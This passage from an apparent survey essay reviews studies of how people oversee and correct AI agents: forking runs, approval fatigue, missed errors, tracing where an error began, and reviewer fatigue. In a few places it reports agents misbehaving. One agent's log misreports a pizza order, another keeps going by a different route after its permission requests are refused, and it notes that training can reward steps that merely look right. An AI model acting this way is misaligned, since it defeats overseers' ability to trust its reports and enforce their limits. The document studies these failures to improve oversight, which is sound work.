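*Forking.* In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 12 experienced users of coding agents said that when an agent goes wrong, they usually have to either let it continue and risk the error spreading, or restart it and lose the correct work. The researchers' system, VibeTrace, shows the agent's run as a chain of actions. The user can start a new branch from any earlier action, reusing everything before that point. The old branch stays visible for comparison.

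One participant asked for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent built it in a visual style he didn't want, without asking him. He went back to the point just before the agent began to build, rather than requesting new colours. This kept the features they had already agreed on. He then told the agent to settle the design first, and it asked him several questions about style before building anything.

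The controlled study tested whether people understand a run better when they see it as a chain of actions. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, such as where an error had occurred. With VibeTrace, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the coding agent's ordinary text log. This is good evidence that the display helps people find errors, which they must do before choosing where to fork. But nobody in this study corrected an agent, so the evidence for forking itself comes from the interviews and a few cases like the meal application.

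VibeTrace can also turn a correction into a written rule, called a skill, and reuse it in later tasks. From the meal application, it derived the rule that the agent should agree on the design before building. On 20 software repairs, with five attempts at each, an agent succeeded in 68% of attempts with such skills and 65% without them, and cost 15.5% less to run with them. The benchmark's own tests triggered the feedback, which consisted of stock sentences such as a request to look for the root cause more carefully. The lower cost is encouraging, but three more successes in 100 attempts could easily be luck, and the result is weak evidence about corrections from people.

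Forks are attractive as training data because both branches start from the same point and differ only in what came next. Developers could use the two branches as a preference pair. But the second branch also had the reviewer's instruction, and if that contained a fact the agent couldn't have known, the pair has the same problem as an ungrounded edit.

Taking over is the most exact intervention, because the reviewer does the step personally. It is also the only one that helps when the agent can't do the step at all, for instance because a website requires proof that the user is human. But the agent then has to continue from a situation it didn't create.

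Agents also have to adapt when the user sends new instructions instead of taking over. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 165 web tasks. Each agent started with an incomplete or mistaken request and received the missing details or the correction about 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% without the message, and Mistral Large 3 completed 22%, compared with 8%. When the original request contained a mistake, most agents almost never succeeded without the correction, while Opus succeeded more than half the time with it.

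These models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The comparison doesn't show how much the late timing hurt, because the other runs never received the full request. It does show that on tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 failed both with and without the added requirement, the message made it write about 2,600 more tokens on average before it failed.

### What users do in practice

Huq and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with CowPilot. Half of the tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the rest themselves. On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person 1.6. On their own tasks, the figures were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps for the 400 recordings, but these averages imply only about 500.)

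The researchers sorted the participants into four styles:

- *Hands-off* users hardly ever stepped in.
- *Hands-on* users stepped in often, mostly late in the task, and took turns with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users stepped in selectively and earlier, and then usually handed control back.
- *Takeover* users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers had told the sorting program to find four groups, and 20 people are too few to establish that there are exactly four. The differences still matter for anyone who learns from such records. If a hands-off user doesn't step in, that is very weak evidence that the agent was right. A takeover may not mean that the agent made a mistake, either, since people stepped in to correct errors but also to deal with awkward menus or express a preference they hadn't mentioned. For example, a user might think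 of a brand of toothpaste only when the agent is about to buy another one.

Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments. They report that training raised accuracy by more than 60 percentage points, but the untrained models had been very inaccurate. Before training, Gemma 27B asked for help at nearly every step. After training, it was right 85.3% of the time, the same accuracy as a program that never asks. It caught only about 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised about as many false alarms. Users still rated an agent with such predictions 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original. Fewer interruptions may explain the higher ratings, but so may differences between the two groups, which were mostly made up of different people. Even a perfect predictor would only reproduce users'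 habits, including their failure to step in when they should have.

Much larger records exist for coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user messages, from developers who agreed to share them. It defines a turn as everything the agent does in response to one message. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

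Pushback includes corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work. The rate is a rough estimate, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed with human experts only 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. The definition also covers users who change their minds, which isn't the agent's fault. The records leave out sessions in which the user gave up and saved nothing.

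Even so, developers correct finished turns far more often than they interrupt running ones. One likely reason is that the median turn lasts only about 20 seconds, so the wait is usually short. But one turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more, and interrupting one of those early could save a lot of work.

Users are also especially likely to interrupt when the agent has finished planning and is about to carry out the plan. This step was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. Many developers apparently read the plan and stop the agent before it changes any code. This supports letting people edit plans, since they already redirect the agent at that point.

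### Repairing one step or starting again

A local fix keeps the work that was right and leaves less to recheck. It works well when the other steps stay the same and only their inputs change. For example, after a correction from 10% to 5%, the agent still subtracts the deposit and divides by three.

He, Kim and colleagues tested the limits of local fixes by damaging good plans for maths problems and then describing the needed repair to a language model. The model rewrote either the whole plan or only the selected part, and the researchers ran the revised plan. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

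| Repair needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% |
| Average | 84% | 54.5% |

Local rewriting left the other steps unchanged. It worked about as well when the plan's structure stayed the same, but usually failed when the structure had to change. If the hotel plan had no step for the deposit, for example, the model would have to add one and make the division use its result, which it can't do reliably when it sees only the tax step. Showing the model the complete plan raised the average to 66%, so missing context was only part of the problem.

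The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructions for the whole plan identified steps by number, while those for local rewriting only referred to the selected part. The model was also GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer one would probably make fewer such errors. But a fix that changes which steps the plan needs will probably still cause more trouble than one that changes a value.

If part of the run is still good, the best place to fork is after the last decision the reviewer wants to keep. This is often well before the problem became visible. The VibeTrace user noticed the wrong colours in the finished application, but he wanted to change the agent's earlier decision to start building without asking.

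Restarting a short run can be faster than finding and correcting the error. If the hotel agent needs 10 seconds per step, it can redo the whole bill in 50 seconds. A reviewer who needs 15 seconds to inspect each step would take 45 seconds to find the error in step 3, and the agent would then need another 30 seconds to redo steps 3 to 5. But restarting without an explanation helps only if the error was random. If the agent assumed 10% because it had never seen the contract, it will probably do so again.

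Sometimes the plan itself is wrong, and correcting one step isn't enough. Suppose the reviewer learns that one of the three guests stayed only two nights, and changes 12 room-nights to 10 in step 1. With 5% tax, the agent then gets 1,260 euros, subtracts the deposit and divides the remaining 1,160 by three, which gives 386.67 euros each. The inputs and arithmetic are now correct, but the plan still splits the bill as if everyone had stayed equally long. The guest who left early therefore pays 168 euros too much, and the other two each pay 84 too little. The agent should keep the room price, the tax rate and the deposit, drop the five steps, and work out each guest's share separately.

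## Whether reviewers find the errors they could correct

So far, the hotel reviewer has always known the contract and noticed that step 3 was wrong. Real reviewers have to find an error before they can correct it. The argument that people oversee a system better when they can correct its steps has four premises:

1. The reviewer can see the steps.
2. The steps show what the system really did.
3. The reviewer notices the faulty step.
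4. The correction takes effect.

If all four premises hold, the reviewer can fix an error that a glance at the result would have missed. But if each premise holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones do, the reviewer repairs only 41% of the faulty steps.

### What the steps leave out

Most agents show their steps in some form. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool whose agent works in a web browser, displays the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check this agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

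A list of actions doesn't show what the agent failed to do, so an omission leaves no faulty step for a reviewer to correct. In one task, participants asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website. In most of the runs that went wrong, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section. Participants in the second study wanted the display to show what the agent had looked for but not found.

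A reviewer may also see a step but be unable to tell what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the agent asked for approval by showing a command, but the user couldn't tell from it what would happen to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

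Reading an agent's steps isn't enough to find an error when the agent's account of them is wrong. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two in the cart. This is a single case, and the participant could have checked the live browser.

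Training can also make the steps less informative. Where reviewers can't tell good steps from bad ones, training on their judgments favours steps that look right, whether or not they reflect how the system reached its answer. Reviewers would then see fewer errors even if the system made just as many. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk for debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge. A system that recognises the right answer but can't explain it may do better by defending a wrong answer that is easier to argue for. Both are arguments about incentives, not measurements, and the size of the effect probably depends on how well reviewers understand the subject.

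### Three studies of people checking an agent

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants use an agent to run three tasks at once. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve answers about how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for young visitors, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another run, a participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

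The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet, together with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the checklist.

The flowchart probably did worst because it showed the overall process, which often looked reasonable even when the answer was wrong. Participants gave this as their reason for accepting wrong answers. A flowchart of the hotel bill would have the same weakness, because all five operations are right and the mistake is in the 10%. However, each display had its own set of tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones. People also spent the most time with the checklist.

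The third study compared the ordinary display with a checklist linked to the full record of the agent's actions. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The table uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

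| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display, not from finding more errors. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The 41 seconds saved apply only to the errors people found, and across all answers the saving was about 12 seconds.

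The participants missed almost half of the wrong answers, even though they had experience with agents, knew they were there to judge the answers, and could search the web. Samples this small can show that such a problem exists, but they are too small to show which display is better. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the redesign may help much more than it seemed to, or may do harm. A study would need about 140 wrong answers per display, roughly six times as many as this one had, to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 70% in the share of errors found.

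The rise in false confidence is also uncertain, since its interval barely excludes zero, but it has a plausible explanation. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A reviewer who relied on the ticks would accept the agent's mistake.

### How often people approve without looking

Approving or blocking an action is simpler than finding a faulty step, because the reviewer only has to recognise whether one proposed action is a bad idea. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are harmless.

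Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

These figures may understate how often developers in general catch dangerous commands. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no projects of their own to lose, and Anthropic was using the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The drop over a session might also be partly due to which testers remained, since those who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 requests sooner. But even if the true catch rate were three times as high, developers would still approve most dangerous commands.

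The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking each action and step in when something looks wrong. This can be a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only for errors they notice.

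People who carefully check an AI agent's finished work don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. The figures are self-reported, and the true share could well be higher.

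### Why frequent requests become a habit

Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful and it takes ten seconds to read a request properly. A careful reviewer then spends almost 17 minutes reading for each harmful request they find. Approving everything saves that time and is right 99 times out of 100, and the reviewer may never hear about the harmful one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

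A careless approval also looks the same as a careful one in the records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, not growing trust. An agent that learned from such approvals to ask less often might be doing so only because its user was tired.

Requests to edit might work better, because the reviewer has to think about what the text should be. Some evidence for this comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Plans are much rarer, and are about what the user wants rather than the details of a command. But they also give people more to disagree with, so attention alone doesn't explain the gap.

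The options reviewers are given also affect what they approve. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that lets users limit how far a permission extends, for example to one folder. Of its 16 participants, only three had said beforehand that they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. With the new system, they granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time, about 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. Limited permissions reduce the damage a careless approval can do, but this result doesn't show that people became better at spotting harmful requests.

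Reviewers can also give less detailed feedback as they do more reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share of approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

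Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. That argument is weak, since a good change gives a reviewer less to comment on. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code.

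Reviewers will therefore probably respond to editing requests out of habit if these appear as often as permission requests. They can leave the text unchanged and press "Continue", which amounts to approving it. Forcing them to change something would be worse, because they would edit text that was already right. Editing is most likely to correct errors when requests are rare and the reviewer knows something relevant, such as the tax rate in the contract.

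### Where an error shows and where it began

A reviewer can notice that something is wrong without knowing which step to correct. In the hotel bill example, the guests see a wrong total at step 5, but the error began at step 3.

It can even be unclear which of two steps is at fault, because the first may look wrong only in light of the second. Suppose the hotel guests arrive on 3 May and leave on 7 May. The system writes that the stay covers five days, which is true if both dates count. It then treats those days as nights and concludes that three people need 15 room-nights, but they stay only four nights and need 12.

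Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe this with two checks. A step passes the *incoming* check if it follows from the problem and the steps before it. It passes the *outgoing* check if it is a valid basis for the next step. Let I_i and O_i be 1 if step i passes the respective check and 0 if it fails. The earliest warning from incoming checks alone comes at

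τ_in = min { i : I_i = 0 }

and the earliest warning from both comes at

τ_both = min { i : I_i = 0 or O_i = 0 }

The second, τ_both, can never come later than the first, because it adds the outgoing check to the incoming one. In the example, the outgoing check flags a problem at the five days, and the incoming check only at the 15 room-nights. Wang and colleagues prove that no method based only on incoming checks can always find τ_both, since two solutions can have the same incoming results and different outgoing ones.

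This is a disadvantage of approving actions one at a time. When the agent asks for approval, the next step doesn't exist yet, so the reviewer has only the incoming evidence. Someone who reviews the finished run can also see what each step led to, but by then the agent may already have charged the guests' cards.

Even τ_both marks only the point where an error becomes detectable. The error itself could be in that step, the next one, or an earlier one. Wang and colleagues therefore split the suspicious pair of steps into smaller steps and check again. They then shortlist possible sources of the error and compare them, partly by rewriting them. They report consistent improvements over other methods on several kinds of reasoning, including medical questions.

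*DeFA* (2026) applies a different test to agents. A step is a possible root cause if the agent could have acted correctly there and doing so would have turned failure into success. Several steps can qualify, so a language model picks the one that explains the failure most directly. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The method traced the failure to step 16, which matched the human annotation.

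Finding the origin of a failure by hand takes a lot of work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run can have hundreds of steps, that the task may require expert knowledge, and that people's answers are often inconsistent. Models also disagree. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading models each named one step as the cause of failure in each of 1,496 unsuccessful runs. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346 (23%). The remaining 384 (26%) had no majority and went to manual review. Agreement doesn't prove that the models were right, since they may share blind spots.

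### Corrections that change nothing

The fourth premise can fail even when the reviewer has found the right problem. Only two of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay less at the aquarium. One noticed because the agent asked, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both requested the resident prices, but the agent didn't provide them to either participant.

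An agent may also find a way around a correction. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. If a reviewer blocks the hotel agent from charging the cards, the block alone doesn't show whether the reviewer wants another payment method or wants someone to check the bill first.

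A correction in the wrong place can also work only partly. If the guest changes the final figure to 470.67 but leaves step 3 alone, the total is right, but a receipt the agent writes from step 3 will still show 10% tax. Restarting from an earlier step avoids this, but only if the reviewer chose the right step.

### Critiques and annotated flaws

AI systems can help by pointing out possible errors for reviewers to check. Recchia and colleagues describe early experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw model-written critiques than when they had no help. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, then used that code to train models to find errors. Because the developers know where each planted bug is, they can test whether a critique identifies it.

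Recchia and colleagues' FindTheFlaws extends this approach to harder subjects. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammatical rules. Experts confirmed which solutions were right and described or located the errors in the flawed ones. Some errors came from models' own answers and others were planted.

The researchers also tested human experts. The table shows how often the experts correctly judged whether something was flawed, and how often they identified the known error when there was one.

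| Material | Judged correctly | Named the known error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 58% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 90% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 92% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 92% | 60% |

In law and programming, experts were good at telling that something was wrong but much worse at naming the known error. They named it in only 26% of the arguments that reached the right conclusion about the code through faulty reasoning. The hotel bill is a similar case, because its invented discount cancelled the excess tax and left the total correct.

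The figures in the last column may be too low. A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, usually by comparing an expert's description with one other expert's. If an argument had two real flaws and each expert named a different one, that counted as a failure. Still, the skill in the first column is enough for a verdict but not for a useful correction, which requires the skill in the second.

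The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best of them matched or beat individual experts on most of the datasets. Newer automatic checks can do much better than inattentive people. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers stopped only six commands that the check had let through. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, though users in the two groups may have been doing different work.

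This is good evidence for automatic checks on dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how well critiques help people, because the check replaced the reviewer. A warning with a reason might have made the testers look more closely, or they might have learned to dismiss warnings too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments also suggested that models are probably worst at criticising errors they couldn't have fixed themselves.

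### Small decisions before the work starts

Another approach is to ask the reviewer about important choices in advance, so that there are fewer errors to find. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. The system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user picks or ranks a few options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system adds the answer to a summary of the user's preferences and adapts the remaining questions. Finally, it writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow.

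The hotel agent could ask whether to take the tax rate from the contract and whether to split the bill equally or by nights stayed. The second question would have revealed the problem of the guest who left early, which no correction to a single step could fix.

The researchers reconstructed the requirements of 37 real websites and measured the share of those requirements that each document contained. Compared with an ordinary conversation, their method raised the share from 0.36 to 0.55 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (the 54% improvement reported in the abstract), from 0.50 to 0.67 with GPT-5, and from 0.57 to 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the gain came from adapting later questions to earlier answers. In a test on the websites' core functions, multiple-choice questions alone raised the score from 0.58 to 0.62, and adapting the questions raised it to between 0.74 and 0.76.

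In these tests, one language model played the user and another judged the documents. The simulated user answered from a full list of requirements, while real users often don't know what they want until they see it. The test with a real user involved one person and ten projects. That person's documents improved as they answered more questions, but results from one user can't show how well the method works for others.

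Human ratings of the finished websites also rose much less than a model's ratings. The model's ratings rose from 0.34 without any questions to 0.66 with the method, while human ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.52. Some of the improvement may have been lost when the agent built the sites, and the model may also have rated the sites too highly. Asking questions in advance can settle what the agent should do, but someone still has to check the finished work.

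## Time, fatigue and disagreement among reviewers

The kind of feedback reviewers give affects how much their limited time, fatigue and disagreements matter. Shahriari and colleagues made the most direct comparison by having four groups of people do the same task, each with a different kind of feedback.

### Four kinds of feedback on one task

Participants watched short video clips, each with a description such as "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor". Half of the descriptions were right, a quarter had one error, 15% had two, and 10% were completely wrong. One group gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the description was accurate. Another selected the words that were wrong, a third replaced them, and a fourth could write whatever they liked. Everyone had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips. The researchers excluded 13 of the 149 participants for poor answers, which left 136, mostly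 young adults who took part for extra credit.

The group that answered yes or no was fastest, followed by the group that selected words. Correcting and writing freely took much longer and didn't differ significantly from each other. Compared with answering yes or no, selecting words took longer by 1.5 times the typical spread in times, correcting by 4.7 times and writing freely by 4.8 times.

To compare quality, the researchers split each description into parts, such as the person, the action, the object and the place. Each score was the share of parts a participant rightly kept, fixed or removed. A yes-or-no answer earned either full marks or nothing. Free text scored highest overall, while the other three methods didn't differ significantly. But in the last quarter of the session, free text fell below both selection and correction. By then, the people writing free text were working faster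 than the people making corrections.

The most likely explanation is that participants got tired of writing sentences. Every group sped up a lot after the first quarter without losing quality, so speed alone isn't a sign of fatigue. But free text could score above 100% if it added accurate details, so someone who stopped adding them would lose points while still catching every error. The time limit may also have contributed, because only people who averaged 18 seconds or less per clip could finish all 100.

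### A test that included the feedback

The researchers then fine-tuned two video-and-text models to judge whether a description was accurate. They also had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite the shorter kinds of feedback as full sentences. The table shows how often the models judged correctly.

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | With rewritten feedback | Video-LLaVA | With rewritten feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
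| None | 40% | – | 40% | – |
| Yes/no | 80% | 78% | 65% | 26% |
| Selected errors | 80% | 76% | 57% | 39% |
| Corrections | 84% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | – | 75% | – |

The prompt contained the user's feedback on the same clip that the model had to judge, so the results may not show that free text teaches a model the most, or that yes/no answers do well for the little time they take. In one example, the description mentioned bags of books, and the prompt added that the user had answered "NO" when asked whether this was correct. The model then had to say whether the description was accurate, which it could do by copying the user's answer without looking at the video.

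Shahriari and colleagues describe no other prompt for the test, so the scores seem to measure how well a model reads feedback on the current clip, rather than what it has learned from feedback on earlier ones. The results with rewritten corrections also suggest this, because those corrections contained no new facts from users but still raised Video-LLaVA's score from 68% to 82%, higher than with free text.

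The test also used only 10 of the 100 clips, with 80 used for training and 10 for adjusting the method. Each test clip was presumably counted several times with different people's feedback, since ten single results couldn't give a score such as 83.6%. Ten clips are still too few to rank four kinds of feedback, and the models without feedback did worse than a coin flip. The study therefore provides good evidence about people's effort but very little about which feedback is best for training.

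The rewriting does show that it is risky to have a model fill in what reviewers leave out. A "no" doesn't identify the error, so Llama 3 often made one up, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. Similarly, a model that expanded a thumbs down on the hotel bill into a critique might make up an error in the deposit.

### Tired labellers and unread endings

Simple judgments also suffer when the work goes on for weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two gave the same label in longer and longer runs, as people do when they stop thinking about each case.

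Speed was again a poor predictor of disagreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held, and agreement fell most after their pace had levelled off. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop, because the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers attribute this to scheduling, but students working at the same time may also have discussed the tweets, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

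A verdict doesn't show that the reviewer read the whole output. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) had 300 paid annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers. The text was blurred except where they pointed the mouse, so the researchers could see which parts they read. Annotators skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially one they went on to reject.

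This did little harm to the comparisons, since annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed. It matters more for marks and corrections, because a reviewer who stops at the wrong tax rate in step 3 of the hotel bill can rightly reject the bill but will miss a second mistake in step 5.

Reviewers can do better when the display draws their attention to details. *DxHF* (2025) tested a tool that splits two answers into single claims and links the matching ones. With the tool, 160 paid annotators picked the better answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% without it, and took 18 seconds longer per comparison. Guessing would give 50%, so their margin over chance grew from 11.6 to 16.3 points. If mistakes are random, the number of judgments needed for a reliable majority falls with the square of that margin, so about half as many would be enough. The tool would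 then save time whenever an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds.

However, the study used only ten pairs of answers, and "better" meant the answer that an earlier annotator had preferred. Some participants also found the tool distracting for simple questions.

### What an hour of reviewing buys

In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds longer. That implies about 10.5 seconds for marking and 52.5 for correcting. At that rate, a reviewer can mark about 340 sentences in an hour or correct about 70, so a correction has to improve the system about five times as much as a marking to be worth the time, and in their experiment it improved the system slightly less than that.

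But those were single sentences. In a long answer, the reviewer also has to read the rest, whichever kind of feedback they give. De Langis and colleagues' annotators took about a third of a second per word, so an answer of 140 words would take around 45 seconds. The table adds reading time to the figures above, assuming one error per answer and five seconds to give a verdict.

| Extra reading time | Verdicts per hour | Marks per hour | Corrections per hour | What a correction must teach, compared with a mark |
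|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 343 | 69 | 5 times as much |
| 45 seconds | 72 | 65 | 37 | 1.8 times |
| 3 minutes | 19.5 | 18.9 | 15.5 | 1.2 times |
| 10 minutes | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 1.1 times |

When reading takes three minutes, marking the error takes about 3% longer than giving only a verdict, and correcting it takes about 26% longer. This fits the small difference that CH-Wang and colleagues measured with long answers.

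The calculation assumes that people would have read the whole answer anyway. If they would otherwise have stopped halfway, asking for marks also adds the time it takes to read the rest. A correction can take much longer than 52 seconds, for example if the reviewer has to find the hotel contract first.

The total effort also depends on how many judgments a method requires. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how a robot should behave when it brings them things in the kitchen. The participants watched videos of the robot and gave their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and comments in their own words took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. For the third method, comparing pairs of settings, the researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes, when they had completed about 41 of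 153 comparisons. At that pace, the full set would have taken almost two hours.

Participants found commenting less demanding than making comparisons, and less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire. The study was small, and its comparison method was especially laborious because it covered every possible pair. A program that chose the most informative pairs would need fewer. Still, although each comparison was easy, making 153 of them was far more work than writing a few sentences about what was wrong.

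People also tend to save detailed feedback for errors. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), people who could either correct a robot's action or give a verdict on it chose corrections more often after errors and verdicts more often after successes. They spent more time on errors and described them in more detail. This is a sensible use of time, since correct output needs only approval.

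### What it means when two reviewers disagree

| Kind of feedback | Two reviewers of the hotel bill | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Thumbs up and thumbs down | Not if both are judging whether the total is correct |
| Comparison | One prefers the bill with the wrong tax, the other the bill without the deposit | Yes, if they care about different things |
| Mark | One marks "10%", the other all of step 3 | Yes |
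| Critique | "The tax is too high" and "The deposit should be on its own line" | Yes, unless they contradict each other |
| Correction | "5% tax" and "7% tax" | No, although two wordings of the same fix can both be right |
| Intervention | One lets the agent charge the cards, the other stops it | Possibly, but the agent can only do one |

Low agreement on marks often has harmless causes. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), annotators who noticed the same problem in a research paper sometimes marked passages of different lengths. *MisSpans* (2026), which covers false passages in news stories, found much higher agreement when any overlap counted than when marks had to match exactly. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the overlap between people's marks of translation errors scored at most 0.51, where 1 means identical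 marks.

When one reviewer marks an error and another doesn't, the second may simply have missed it. If three reviewers each independently find 40% of the errors, together they find 78%. If the developer keeps only errors that at least two of them marked, 35% remain, fewer than a single reviewer finds. A majority vote therefore suits verdicts on a whole output better than marks on individual errors. But keeping every mark also keeps the false ones. If each reviewer wrongly marks 5% of the correct passages, again independently, the three together mark about 14%.

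Another option is to have a second person revise the first one's marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), this made separate groups of translation reviewers agree more. To test whether the second reviewers were paying attention, the researchers planted false error marks. The reviewers usually removed or changed them, but one left 78.8% in place, so second reviewers can also fall into the habit of approving what they see.

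Averaging is an especially poor way to resolve conflicting corrections. If one reviewer corrects a tax rate to 5% and another corrects it to 7%, someone has to look up the rate, because the average is 6%, which neither reviewer believes and which appears in no contract.

### When averaging works

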